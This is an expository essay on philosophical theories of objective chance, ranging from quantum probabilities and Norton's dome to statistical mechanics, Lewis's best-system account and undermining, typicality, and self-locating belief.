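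Localists recognise objective probabilities only where a principle of indifference works without trouble. That gave them a sensible reply to the cube factory, but their position is much less attractive for the neutron. Rayo's own standard example of objective probability is the decay of a particle, and if that has no objective probability, it is doubtful that anything does.

Quantum theory may offer rationalists a better way to assign probabilities than indifference. The theory represents the state of a system as an arrow in an abstract space, and possible measurement results as directions in that space. In 1957 the mathematician Andrew Gleason considered how someone could assign probabilities to all these results. He required that the probabilities of the alternative results of any one measurement add up to 1, and that the probability of a result be the same whichever compatible quantities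 are measured along with it. If the space has at least three dimensions, very few assignments meet both conditions. Once a person is certain of the results that the state guarantees, all her other probabilities follow, and they agree with the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate probabilities from a quantum state.

An observer who knew the neutron's state and the equation for how it changes could then arrive at 1/2 without being told any chances. This is the most promising way out of the circle, but it depends on Gleason's second condition. Saunders notes in *What is Probability?* that the condition seems harmless but links the probabilities of measurements that nobody could carry out together, and that it may have no physical justification. It does not hold in some versions of quantum theory. If reason alone does not require the condition, the observer needs a further fact about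 the world, and rationalists have not said what it is.

### Functionalism about chance

Functionalists define chance by what it does. In *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories*, Steeger (2018) takes the chance of an outcome to be, at minimum, our best estimate of how often it will occur in repeated observations of a given sort. He was inspired by the physicist Richard Feynman, who explained probability to his students this way.

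Suppose our best estimate is that half of 1,000 new neutrons will decay within 608 seconds. We should expect the number that decay in that time to be within two or three standard deviations of 500. Three standard deviations gives a range of roughly 453 to 547. If the number is within the range we allow, we should keep the estimate. We have not yet used anyone's credence in a single decay. If we apply the same estimate to a series of just one neutron, we get a credence of 1/2 that it will decay within 608 seconds, as the Principal Principle requires.

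The definition is not circular, because it explains chance through frequencies and estimates. It also allows people to be unsure of a chance, since they may not know what sort of observation they are making. If someone shuffles two coins with different biases and hands one over, the person who receives it knows both chances but not which applies.

Steeger deliberately leaves open why an estimate is best. If it is best because neutrons have some physical feature that makes half of them decay, then that feature is what most people mean by chance. If it is best only because physicists agree on it, the definition does not cover neutrons that decayed before physicists existed. He says functionalism requires chances to be at least a matter of agreement between people and allows them to be more. Functionalism is therefore compatible with a probability that belongs to the world, but does not establish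 one.

### Chance as a basic part of the laws

Maudlin thinks chance needs no definition. If the fundamental laws assign a probability to each possible future, given the present state, then these probabilities are a basic part of physics and nothing simpler explains them. He contrasts them with degrees of belief. He finds it incredible that one exact number describes his confidence in string theory, but physicists measure half-lives to within a few parts in ten thousand and keep trying to do better.

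Physicists can test claims about such chances in the usual Bayesian way. The data are far more probable if the true half-life is close to the observed one than if it is far from it, so a physicist's credence soon concentrates near the observed value. Credence in the other values never falls to zero, which Maudlin considers the right attitude.

This view fits scientific practice well, and it also removes the circle, because the observer's credence can match the chance. But it makes the connection between the two mysterious. Saunders separates the question of what chance physically is from the question of why credence should follow it. Taking chance as basic leaves the first question unanswered, which makes the second harder. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *From Chance to Credence*, Lewis argued that anyone who identifies chance with some special feature of the world must explain why knowing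 about that feature should limit what we reasonably expect. For example, if a neutron has an unexplained property with the value 0.5, it is not obvious why this should make anyone half confident of anything.

Ismael raises a further difficulty in *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011). We cannot define chance by what happens, since any frequency is possible whatever the chances are. But chance is also too closely connected to events to be a separate quantity, like mass. If it were separate, a coin could land heads and still have, an hour later, some chance of having landed tails, which nobody can make sense of. On the ideal-observer definition, the coin has no such chance, because an observer who has seen it land heads is certain that it did.

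### Propensities and Humphreys's objection

In the 1950s, Karl Popper proposed that physical chance is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result, partly to make sense of single events in quantum theory. A propensity is supposed to explain frequencies, as the fragility of glass explains why so many dropped glasses break. Saunders objects that calling chance a disposition solves very little, because Popper never said which ordinary physical properties the disposition consists in.

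The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities cannot be probabilities. Suppose a lamp emits a photon that has a propensity of 1/2 to reach a half-silvered mirror. If it reaches the mirror, it has a propensity of 1/2 to pass through, and it cannot pass through without reaching it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But whether the photon passes through cannot influence its earlier tendency to reach the mirror, so that propensity should still be 1/2. Propensities therefore apparently do not obey Bayes' theorem, as probabilities must.

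One reply is that a conditional chance is only a ratio. When the lamp emits the photon, there is a chance of 1/4 that it will reach the mirror and pass through, and a chance of 1/4 that it will pass through. The chance that it reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is the first number divided by the second, which is 1. This does not imply that the later event influences the earlier one. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that Donald Gillies, who attaches propensities to repeatable conditions and not to single events, also denies that the example forces us to give up the standard rules. These replies keep the standard rules by admitting that some conditional chances are not tendencies of anything, which makes the word "propensity" less appealing. Credences do not have this problem, because a person can reason from effects to causes as easily as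 from causes to effects.

### A ball on Norton's dome

The laws of physics leave a neutron's decay open, and they also assign it a probability. To find out which of these matters to the ideal observer, we need a case in which the laws leave the outcome open but assign it no probability. The philosopher John Norton found one in Newton's mechanics, which most people regard as the standard example of a deterministic theory.

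Norton, in *The Dome* (2005), describes a small ball at rest on the highest point of a perfectly smooth dome. He chose the dome's shape so that, at a distance r from the top measured along the surface, gravity gives the ball an outward acceleration of √r. One possible motion is that it stays at the top for ever. But Newton's laws also allow the following motion, for any time T:

- Up to time T, the ball stays at the top, so r = 0.
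- After time T, it slides down in some direction, with r = (t − T)⁴ / 144.

The second line satisfies the law because its acceleration, (t − T)² / 12, equals the square root of r. At time T the ball is still at the top, with no force on it and no acceleration, and there is no first moment at which it moves.

Norton makes this less surprising by reversing the motion in time. If someone slides the ball up the dome at exactly the right speed, it comes to rest at the top and can stay there for any length of time. Newton's laws allow the reverse of every motion they allow, so a ball that has rested at the top for any length of time can slide off. This argument fails for a hemispherical dome, because the ball would take forever to reach the top.

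Suppose the ball has been at rest for an hour, and the ideal observer knows this, the shape of the dome and the laws of motion. How confident should she be that it will move in the next ten seconds? If she considers the ball equally likely to start moving in any future second, she must give each second probability 0, and by Kolmogorov's rule for infinite sums the ball would have probability 0 of ever moving.

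She could instead treat the ball like the neutron and assume that it is equally likely to move in the next second however long it has already waited. The probability that it stays put for t seconds is then e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average waiting time. The neutron's τ is about 877 seconds, but nothing in the laws, the dome or the ball's history gives the ball's τ a value. If she sets τ to ten seconds, her credence that the ball moves in the next ten seconds is 0.63, and if she sets it to ten hours, her credence is 0.0003. Norton says that choosing any value would mean inventing a physical property that the system does not have.

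The dome creates a dilemma for the definition. If perfectly rational observers may differ about the ball, the definition gives no objective probability, which seems correct. But then reasoning cannot settle everything the laws leave open, and the observers agree about the neutron only because they know its half-life. If they must share a single credence about the ball, as strict objective Bayesians would say, then the ball has an objective probability of moving that corresponds to nothing in the laws. Either way, full knowledge and perfect reasoning are not enough to define chance, which makes the circularity objection harder to answer.

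Localists handle the dome better than rationalists do. They can say that the ball has no objective probability of moving in the next ten seconds, because indifference about time causes problems, but that if it moves, it has a 1/4 probability of going off between north and east, because the dome is the same on all sides. Norton agrees that equal probabilities for all directions are natural, but he thinks we add even these for our own comfort and that they are not part of Newton's theory.

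Some philosophers reject the example. Alexandre Korolev, in *Indeterminism, Asymptotic Reasoning, and Time Irreversibility in Classical Physics*, notes that the force on the ball violates a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sharply a force can change from place to place and guarantees that the equation of motion has only one solution. Korolev argues that without this condition Newton's mechanics may allow solutions that are physically impossible. In a later paper, *The Dome: An Unexpectedly Simple Failure of Determinism* (2008), Norton rejects the complaints that the dome is "unphysical", relies on improper idealisations or leaves out part of Newton's theory. The dome can test a definition of objective probability even though nobody could build it from real surfaces, which consist of atoms, because such a definition should work for any coherent set of laws.

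### Four readings of quantum theory

So far we have assumed that the neutron's decay is a matter of chance. Whether it is depends on how we understand quantum theory. The theory's basic equation is deterministic, and probabilities enter only when someone makes a measurement. Saunders explains that physicists who want a clear account of what happens during a measurement have usually changed the theory, either by making the chances part of the basic laws or by adding facts that the standard theory leaves out.

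Collapse theories do the first. In the best-known one, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, a particle's wave function occasionally shrinks to a small region at random. This happens to a single particle about once in several hundred million years, but a detector contains so many particles that millions of collapses happen in it every second. When the products of a neutron's decay reach a detector, these collapses quickly leave it in a definite state, with either a click or no click. Strictly speaking, the chances belong to the collapses, not to the neutron. An ideal observer who knew the whole past would still be unsure whether the detector would click, and her credence would match the chance that the laws assign.

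Bohm's theory, also known as the pilot-wave theory, adds the fact that particles always have exact positions. The wave function guides them along fully determined paths. The ideal observer knows the positions, so her credence in the decay is 0 or 1, as it was for the coin. The probability of one half comes from how the starting positions are distributed, much as the probability of heads comes from the distribution of speeds.

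Saunders notes that once particles have settled into this distribution, which physicists call quantum equilibrium, nobody can reliably prepare them in a more exactly known state. The theory also implies that nobody inside such a world can learn enough about the positions to make more accurate predictions than the Born rule. So although a better camera changes the coin's probability of heads, no possible camera would change the neutron's 1/2. If we defined objective probability by what a physically possible observer could know about the future, we would not have to choose a camera in this case.

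Saunders still finds the theory's account of probability puzzling. What happens to a neutron depends on the path its particles take, while the probability depends on the size of the wave function, and the paths could have produced any frequencies at all without changing the wave function. It is therefore unclear why the wave function should guide our expectations. But the two theories agree about the neutron's half-life, so we cannot tell by counting decays whether the ideal observer would say 1/2 or would simply know the answer. (The many-worlds theory, in which every result occurs, turns the probability into a question about where in the world one is.)

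QBism, which began as "quantum Bayesianism", applies de Finetti's view to physics. According to QBists, a quantum state describes the beliefs of the person who uses it, and the probabilities are her credences about her own future experiences. They treat the Born rule as an extra consistency requirement. It connects her credences about one measurement with her credences about others, but it does not determine which state she should start from. Two people could therefore assign different probabilities to a neutron decaying in the next 608 seconds without either being wrong. QBists give an ideal observer no special authority, because they think there is no objective chance for her credence to match.

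The philosopher Richard Healey criticises this view in *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026). He argues that the QBists' form of the Born rule works only for systems with a finite number of dimensions, but physicists also apply the rule to many other systems. He also points to quantum computers, whose engineers measure how often components produce the wrong state and add extra components to correct the errors. Calling a state an error makes little sense unless some other state is correct. A QBist could answer that an engineer judges errors by her own beliefs. This answer is consistent, but it does not easily explain why engineers with different opinions find the same error rates.

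Healey himself thinks that quantum probabilities are objective but not physical. They are good advice about how confident anyone in a particular situation should be, given everything a person there could know. Nobody has to be in the situation, so the advice also covers events inside a neutron star. The probabilities are objective because physicists treat the Born rule as a standard for everyone, teaching it to students and criticising people whose expectations depart from it.

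This is close to the ideal-observer definition, but Healey's hypothetical person is limited to a place as well as a time. The place matters because, according to relativity, there is no single fact about which distant events have already happened. A person can know only about events from which light could have reached her. "Everything up to t" is therefore not a well-defined body of information, and the time-indexed version needs a correction.

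Healey (2016) illustrates this in *Local Causality, Probability and Explanation* with two linked photons that travel to distant detectors, Alice's and Bob's. Before either detection, the chance that Alice's photon registers as vertically polarised is 1/2. Suppose Bob's photon registers as vertical. At a place that light from Bob's detection has reached but light from Alice's has not, the chance for Alice's photon is 0.75 if the detectors are at 30 degrees to each other, and 1 if they are aligned. Next to Alice's detector, just before her detection, it is still 1/2. Observers at these two places who reason perfectly and know everything that could have reached them should therefore have different credences in the same event. Neither is mistaken, so an objective probability needs a location as well as a time.

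Healey's account avoids the circularity objection, because the number comes from quantum theory and not from the imaginary person's reasoning. It also explains why credence should follow chance, since the whole purpose of these probabilities is to give advice about credence. It does not explain why the advice is so good. Physicists' standards cannot make half of all neutrons decay within 608 seconds. Healey regards the observed frequencies as strong evidence for accepting quantum theory, but he denies that the probabilities are frequencies or physical tendencies that could produce those frequencies.

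## A gas in a box and probabilities in a deterministic world

Physicists relied on probabilities long before quantum theory. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann and others explained heat by the motion of molecules that obey Newton's laws, which are deterministic apart from unusual cases like Norton's dome. Suppose a partition keeps a gas in the left half of a box. When someone removes the partition, the gas spreads through the whole box, and nobody has ever seen it gather in the left half again. Newton's laws allow this, but physicists consider it extremely improbable. That probability has to mean something, even though the positions and velocities of the molecules at one moment determine what the gas will do later.

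### Why a gas spreads out

A microstate is the exact position and velocity of every molecule. For 100 molecules this takes 600 numbers, three for each position and three for each velocity, so physicists picture each microstate as a point in a space of 600 dimensions. The standard measure of a set of microstates is the volume it fills in this space. This measure suits Newton's laws because the volume stays the same as the molecules move. After an hour, the microstates that started in one region fill a region of a different shape but the same volume. A macrostate is a description of large-scale properties, such as temperature, pressure and density, that a huge number of microstates share.

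Confining one molecule to the left half of the box halves the volume, and confining all 100 halves it a hundred times. If the molecules are independent, the probability that they are all on the left is therefore

2^(−100), or about 8 in 10³¹

If the molecules took up a new random arrangement a billion times a second, we would wait about 40 trillion years on average to find them all on the left. In 96 per cent of the total volume, between 40 and 60 molecules are on the left.

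A gas that starts on the left spreads out because nearly all its possible starting microstates lead to an even spread. Fast molecules soon cross the box several more times than slow ones, so almost any smooth distribution of speeds leaves each molecule about equally likely to be in either half. Similarly, almost any smooth distribution of speeds for a tossed coin makes heads and tails about equally likely. An exception would occur if someone reversed every velocity after the gas had spread, because the molecules would retrace their paths into the left half. But because motion preserves volume in phase space, the microstates that put every molecule on the left an hour later fill only 2^(−100) of the total.

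Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. Suppose we find 80 molecules on the left and 20 on the right. Nearly all the microstates that fit this description lead to a more even spread, as we expect. But nearly all of them also came from a more even spread, so counting microstates would lead us to conclude that the gas bunched up by accident, when in fact someone had just removed the partition.

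In *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, Eddy Chen (2020) calls the future the easy part of the problem and the past the hard part. The usual solution to the hard part, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. Boltzmann's entropy is proportional to the logarithm of a macrostate's volume, so a low-entropy macrostate fills very little of the space of microstates. The early universe is an odd candidate for low entropy because its matter was spread almost evenly, like a gas with high entropy, but physicists answer that its gravitational state was very special. John Earman objected that nobody has properly defined the entropy of the early universe, and Chen accepts that the details must wait for a quantum theory of gravity.

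### A number the ideal observer does not need

If an observer knew every molecule's position and velocity, their credence that all the molecules would be on the left in an hour would be 0 or, very rarely, 1. The ideal-observer definition is therefore as trivial for a gas as it was for a coin.

However, 2^(−100) seems to be more than a measure of our ignorance. In *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, Maudlin points out that lukewarm water failed to separate into ice and boiling water long before anyone existed to have beliefs about it. Barry Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, gives an example from Bohm's theory, which is deterministic. Nobody in a Bohmian world can send a signal faster than light, but only because the particles' starting positions follow a certain distribution. Loewer finds it awkward to say that something so much like a law results from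 our ignorance.

Ismael argues that the laws of motion do not determine the number either. Someone could divide the possibilities into "all on the left", "all on the right" and "anything else", and give each a probability of 1/3, without contradicting Newton's laws. Physicists can adjust the measure to fit the evidence, and the behaviour of real gases is overwhelming evidence against these equal probabilities. But that does not settle what kind of fact makes one measure right and another wrong.

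### Chance as part of the best summary

David Lewis tried to answer this question for chances in general. He thought the basic facts about our world are what happens at each place and time, like the tiles of a mosaic, and that everything else, including the laws of nature, depends on the pattern they form. Philosophers call this view Humean supervenience, after David Hume, who denied that we ever observe necessary connections between events. On Lewis's best-system account, the laws are the general truths in the best summary of the whole pattern, past and future. The best summary is the one that best balances simplicity, strength (how much it tells us) and fit (how probable it makes what actually happens). The chance of an event is the probability that the laws in this summary give it.

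Suppose a world contains only 1,000 coin tosses, of which 507 land heads in no obvious order. A list of all the results would be complete but very long. A law that gives every toss the same chance of heads is much simpler, and we can compare different values of that chance by how well they fit the results.

| Chance of heads in the proposed law | Probability of the actual results, compared with a chance of 0.5 |
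|---|---|
| 0.5 | The same |
| 0.507 | 1.1 times as high |
| 0.7 | About 2 × 10³⁵ times lower |

Changing 0.5 to 0.507 barely improves the fit, so the best summary probably uses the simpler number. The chance of heads in this world is then exactly one half, although the frequency is not. The account also avoids the worst problem of finite frequentism, because a coin tossed once and then melted down can still have a one-half chance of heads if the best summary covers all coins.

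It also offers a way out of the circularity objection. The ideal observer seemed unable to know the neutron's half-life unless we told her the chances. If chances depend on the pattern of events, an observer who saw the whole pattern could work them out. In Maudlin's world where every tritium atom decays early, Lewis would say the physicists there are right about tritium's half-life, because it really is shorter in that world.

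### The Albert and Loewer proposal

Loewer and the philosopher David Albert use Lewis's account to argue, against Lewis himself, that a deterministic world can have chances other than 0 and 1. *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis* lists the three parts of their proposed theory of the world, which they call the Mentaculus:

- the fundamental laws of motion;
- the Past Hypothesis;
- the Statistical Postulate, a uniform distribution, by the standard measure, over all the microstates compatible with the low-entropy start.

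To calculate the chance of an event, we take the starting microstates that fit both the Past Hypothesis and the large-scale history so far, and find what share of them, by volume, leads to the event. *Mentaculus Laws and Metaphysics* applies this to a die. Among the possible worlds in which someone rolls a die in a certain way, about a sixth, by volume, end with a five. The actual world has only one microstate, which already determines how the die will land, but the chance of a five is still 1/6.

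Loewer argues that the Statistical Postulate belongs among the laws because it adds a great deal of information and very little complexity. Combined with the other two parts, it is supposed to yield all of statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of molecules. The argument does not depend on what anyone knows. If gases had regularly gathered in the corners of their containers, the best summary of history would have included a different distribution, even if no people had ever existed.

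On this account, the chance is a fact about the world that differs from the ideal observer's credence. She could work out that the chance of a five is 1/6 while being certain how the die will land. But like Glynn's chances, the 1/6 depends on the level at which we describe the roll, and Albert and Loewer still have to explain why the large-scale level is the right one.

Loewer also explains why these chances should guide belief. A law that gives rain a chance of 0.9 is informative about rain only if we let the number affect our confidence. So when we judge how well a system fits history, we are already using its chances to guide our credences. Someone who instead set her credence in rain to 1 minus its "chance" would judge a different system to be best, one with all the numbers reversed, and would end up with the same credence of 0.9. Loewer recommends setting credence equal to chance because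 that is the simplest rule. He admits that his argument does not show that people who ignore the chances will lose their bets. At most they will probably lose, which matters only to people who already care about chances.

### A future that would make the present chance false

Lewis called one problem with his account the "big bad bug". Suppose a world consists of exactly ten coin tosses, and its best system gives heads a chance of 1/2 if there are four, five or six heads in total, and otherwise a chance equal to the frequency of heads. The first four tosses are two heads and two tails, and the world will contain five heads in total, so the chance of heads is 1/2.

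After the fourth toss, the chance that the remaining six tosses all land heads is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. But if that happened, the world would contain eight heads, and the chance of heads would have been 0.8 all along. The present chances therefore allow a future that would make them false, which philosophers call undermining.

This conflicts with the Principal Principle. Let H be the history of the first four tosses and T the theory that the chance of heads is 1/2. Under the principle, someone who knows H and T should have a credence of 1/64 in six more heads. But in this world T implies that there are at most six heads in total, so she can rule out six more and her credence should be 0.

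Lewis and others repaired the principle by asking what the chances are given that T is true:

Cr(A | H and T) = Ch(A | T)

Of the 64 ways the last six tosses could turn out, 50 keep the total between four and six heads. Each of these 50 now gets a credence of 1/50, and six heads in a row gets 0. The new rule can also change the credence in heads on a single toss. If the first four tosses had been three heads and a tail, 41 continuations would keep T true, and only 16 of them begin with heads. Someone who knew T should then have a credence of 16/41, or about 0.39, in heads on the fifth toss. Expecting tails after a run of heads is correct here because T contains information about the later tosses, although it is usually a mistake.

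In a world with as many events as ours, knowing T would rule out very few futures, so the old and new rules almost always give nearly the same answer. Loewer also notes that the contradiction depends on the history being complete. After eight heads in ten tosses, another thousand tosses could bring the frequency back to one half. In *Who's Afraid of Undermining*, Peter Vranas argues that the original principle may not contradict Humean supervenience. In *Humean Supervenience Rebugged* (2014), Suki Finn argues that the problem survives Lewis's repair because Lewis misdiagnosed its source.

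Undermining is also a problem for the time-indexed version of the ideal-observer definition. The observer is supposed to know the dynamics but nothing about what happens after t. On Lewis's account, the laws summarise the whole of history, so she cannot know them without knowing something about the future. Someone who combines the definition with this account must either let her have this information or leave her unsure of the laws, in which case her credence may differ from the chance.

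### Bostrom's 995 tosses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, offers a counterexample to the new rule as well. In his example, a world contains 1,000 coin tosses, and its best system gives heads a chance of exactly 1/2 if between 495 and 505 of them land heads. After 995 tosses there have been 500 heads and 495 tails, in no particular order. The final number of heads will therefore be between 500 and 505, so anyone who knows the history so far can deduce that the chance is 1/2. Under the new rule, that person's credence in heads on toss 996 must be exactly 1/2.

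Bostrom thinks she could reasonably prefer to bet on heads. She may not be certain that Humean supervenience is true, and may suspect that the coin has a propensity independent of the pattern of results. A slight excess of heads is evidence that this propensity favours heads. If she were sure there was a propensity and had a uniform prior over its value, her credence in heads would be 501/997, or about 0.5025.

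Lewis could reply that the chance is always equal to the frequency, which nobody could know exactly before the last toss. But then simplicity would have no effect on chances, even in the sort of case where it ought to matter. Bostrom instead adds the assumption of Humean supervenience, HS, to the rule:

Cr(A | H and T and HS) = Ch(A | T)

The amendment removes one reason for preferring heads but leaves another. A follower of de Finetti could be certain that there are no propensities, judge the 1,000 tosses exchangeable and initially consider every total number of heads equally probable. After 995 tosses, her credence in heads would also be 501/997. Adding T and HS gives her no information she had not already taken into account, so the amended rule implies that she is unreasonable, but it is hard to see why she would be. Her credence exceeds 1/2 by only a quarter of a percentage point, but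 as Bostrom says of his own example, the effects of undermining are also tiny in most real cases, and Lewis took it seriously.

Bostrom's own theory is closer to the ideal-observer definition. He says A has objective probability x, relative to a set of truths, if every reasonable person who knew those truths and accepted Humean supervenience would have credence x in A. By "reasonable" he means roughly sane, able to learn from experience at about the normal rate, and free of limits on computing power. A chance is an objective probability relative to the laws and past events of some "field of knowledge". The gambler's field covers easily observed facts, such as a coin's shape and its past results. A fair toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads relative to this field, even in a deterministic world, where its chance relative to the field of fundamental physics is 0 or 1.

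This explains why chance should guide belief, since chance is already defined partly in terms of reasonable credence. It also bears on the reference-class problem. In Bostrom's example, a British man's risk of getting cancer within a year rises from 0.6 to 7 per cent as we learn that he is 81 and has always smoked. No natural field of knowledge has its boundary at any of these facts, so Bostrom doubts that a chance is defined for the man's getting cancer, although he allows that insurers might usefully define a field of their own.

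But the theory is still circular. The laws of the gambler's field include the statement that coins like this one have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and reasonable people agree on 1/2 because they know this law. Bostrom tries to identify laws without mentioning chance. Roughly, they are the simplest set of statements that, together with a short stretch of recent history, supports the same forecasts as the whole of the past. He concedes that this is not a definition, because he has to use the idea of a law to say which worlds it applies to.

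### Whose idea of simplicity?

The best-system account doesn't mention an observer, but it does rely on someone's standards for judging summaries. People value simplicity and strength partly because they have limited memories and short lives. A creature that could memorise every event might see no point in simplicity, and so might recognise no chances. How simple a system is also depends on the language used to state it. Lewis proposed comparing systems in a language whose basic words stand for "natural" properties, such as mass and charge. But he also said that natural properties are the ones that appear in laws, which makes it hard to identify either the properties or the laws without the other.

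His main reply was that the standards may not matter much. If nature is kind, one system will be so much better than the others that it ranks first under any sensible way of balancing the virtues. Höltgen objects that this assumes a "tremendous kindness of nature" and perhaps a weak notion of objectivity.

The coin tosses show how such kindness might work. With 507 heads in 1,000 tosses, the choice between 0.5 and 0.507 depends on how much we value a round number. With 507,000 heads in a million tosses, a chance of 0.507 makes the results about 4 × 10⁴² times as probable as a chance of 0.5 does, and hardly anyone would accept a fit that much worse to get a round number. Standards of simplicity therefore wash out much as priors do, and fail to in the same kinds of cases, such as an isotope of which only five atoms ever exist.

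Fit is also hard to compare in an infinite world. Bostrom points out that if there are infinitely many tosses, a system that gives each actual result a chance of 0.7 and one that gives each a chance of 0.3 both give the whole history probability 0. By Lewis's measure they fit equally well, though the first is obviously better. We could compare the systems over longer and longer finite stretches, but the result could depend on the order in which we take the tosses, as the limiting frequency did for the coin on the train.

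Defenders can accept that people choose the standards and still deny that chance is subjective. Once we fix the standards, which system is best depends only on what happens in the world, not on what anyone believes. Similarly, people chose the metre, but they do not decide how many metres high a mountain is. This reply works where all sensible standards agree. Where they disagree, the chance depends on which standards we choose, whereas the height of a mountain is the same in metres and feet.

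Another objection, from Maudlin, is that laws cannot explain events if they only summarise them. A chance of one half would not explain why half the tosses landed heads, because those tosses are part of what makes the chance one half. Loewer answers that nobody has explained how a law or a propensity could "govern" events either. Critics might add that, without governing laws, the order we see would be a vast coincidence. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025) gives the reply available to Lewis's followers, which is that nobody can say what most possible worlds are like without a theory that supplies a measure over them.

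### What nearly all starting states do

Some physicists and philosophers explain the behaviour of gases without assigning probabilities to microstates. They call behaviour typical if nearly all possible starting states lead to it. A gas released in the left half of a box typically spreads out, and they consider this enough to explain why it does.

Maudlin's main example is a ball bouncing down a board with rows of pins. The ball's starting position determines its whole path. If the board has 20,000 rows, all but about one in 100 million starting positions, by volume, should send the ball to the right at between 48 and 52 per cent of the pins it hits. A result in this range is therefore typical. Neither direction is typical at the eighth pin, because about half of the starting positions send the ball left and half send it right.

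On the typicality view, most single events therefore have no probability. Maudlin considers this a small loss, because scientists test probabilities only against large collections of results. The loss matters more to someone betting on the eighth pin. She can use the typical frequency as her credence if she has no reason to think this pin is special, but that is a further rule about belief that does not follow from the physics.

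"Nearly all" also needs a measure. Counting microstates doesn't help, because infinitely many have every molecule in the left half, as many in the mathematical sense as there are in total. Defenders reply that they need only a rough distinction between large and small sets, and that many measures give the same one. If we replace the standard measure with one that gives some microstates up to a million times their usual weight, the share with all 100 molecules on the left is still at most 8 in 10²⁵. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that a value such as 1/3 means nothing for a measure whose only purpose is to define "most". *Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) likewise treats the uniform measure over quantum states as a way to show that most of them look like thermal equilibrium, not as a guess made in ignorance.

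This reply makes the choice of measure matter less, but a measure must still be chosen. A measure that puts nearly all its weight on the left-half microstates is mathematically possible, and Maudlin can only advise people who dislike the standard measure to pick another but not "go nuts". One reason to prefer the standard measure is that the motion preserves it. But Maudlin himself asks why we should infer anything from a fact about motion about the universe's initial state, the only state that no earlier motion produced.

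In *Counting Steps*, Hagar and Sergioli (2011) ask why we should expect to observe left-half microstates rarely, even if they are rare by some measure. They also note that two typical states need not form a typical pair. For example, two boxes of gas could each be in an ordinary microstate, but the pair would be atypical if both were in exactly the same one. They prefer to call a state probable if it takes few computational steps to reach from the initial state of the universe. This definition avoids the standard measure but requires several assumptions, including the unproved one that P and NP, two classes of computational problems, are different.

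Calling a single world typical also raises a problem. If a typical microstate is one that belongs to no set of measure zero, then no microstate is typical, because each one forms a set of measure zero by itself. Maudlin avoids this by applying the word only to behaviour. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) proposes to count a world as typical if it passes every statistical test that a computer could carry out, in the sense defined by the mathematician Per Martin-Löf. An endless series of alternating heads and tails would fail, because a short program could pick out the pattern. Under this definition, the claim that our world is typical has a definite meaning, but it still depends on the choice of measure.

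The typicality view explains gases better than it explains dice. A gas of 10²⁰ molecules is so nearly certain to spread out that the rule "expect what is typical" is enough to predict its behavior. But no face is typical for a single roll of a die, so the rule doesn't explain why 1/6 is the right credence.

### A single starting state

Chen has proposed a quantum theory that removes the need to justify a choice of measure over starting states. In the usual quantum version of the Mentaculus, the Past Hypothesis allows many initial wave functions for the universe, and the Statistical Postulate assigns them probabilities. Chen replaces the wave function with a density matrix. Physicists generally use a density matrix to average over a system's possible quantum states when they do not know its exact state, but Chen treats one as the actual state of the universe. Exactly one density matrix spreads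 evenly over all the quantum states that the Past Hypothesis allows, and he makes it a law that the universe began in that state. He calls this theory the Wentaculus.

The even spread is now a feature of one physical state, so nobody has to interpret it as a credence, a frequency or a summary. But the spread still depends on where we draw the boundary of the low-entropy macrostate, which Chen admits is vague. Other probabilities also remain, since a collapse theory still needs chances for its collapses and Bohm's theory still needs a distribution over the particles' starting positions.

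If we combine the Wentaculus with the many-worlds theory, however, there are no collapses or hidden positions, and the laws allow only one possible history of the universe. Emily Adlam's *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (2022) discusses this kind of possibility, which Roger Penrose called "strong determinism". The ideal observer could deduce the complete history of such a universe from the laws alone, without knowing the initial conditions. Physicists living in it would still assign a probability of one half to seeing a neutron decay within 608 seconds.

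## Knowing the whole world but not one's place in it

Someone who could deduce the complete history of the universe might still not know her place in it. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and therefore know every fact about it. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is.

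Lewis also borrows a more ordinary example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering the Stanford library. He finds a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library, but he cannot learn from these books alone that he is Lingens, or that he is standing in aisle five on floor six.

Lingens and the gods lack self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. A claim about the world is true for everyone in it or for no one, but "I live on the tallest mountain" is true for one god and false for the other. Neither god could therefore learn which one he is from a complete description of their world.

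Suppose the gods' world is deterministic, and they know its dynamics and initial conditions. Their credence in every claim about the world is then 0 or 1, but each could have a credence of 1/2 that he lives on the tallest mountain. Complete knowledge of the world therefore does not rule out intermediate credences, even under determinism. But this 1/2 is not the probability of any event, because both gods already know everything about how the world is, including that the manna-thrower lives on the tallest mountain.

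### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Nothing in Lewis's story makes 1/2 the right credence for either god. The philosopher Adam Elga defends a rule that would in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in a base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should now have a credence of 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

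Elga's general rule is that if two people in the same world are in situations that feel exactly alike, someone who could be either should give the two possibilities equal credence. The rule applies only to possibilities within a single world, so it does not require anyone to take seriously the idea that nothing exists except her own deluded brain.

He argues for the rule with a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake up in the same state of mind. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

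1. It should be 0.1, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 0.1, because the coin made no difference to the duplication.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 0.1.

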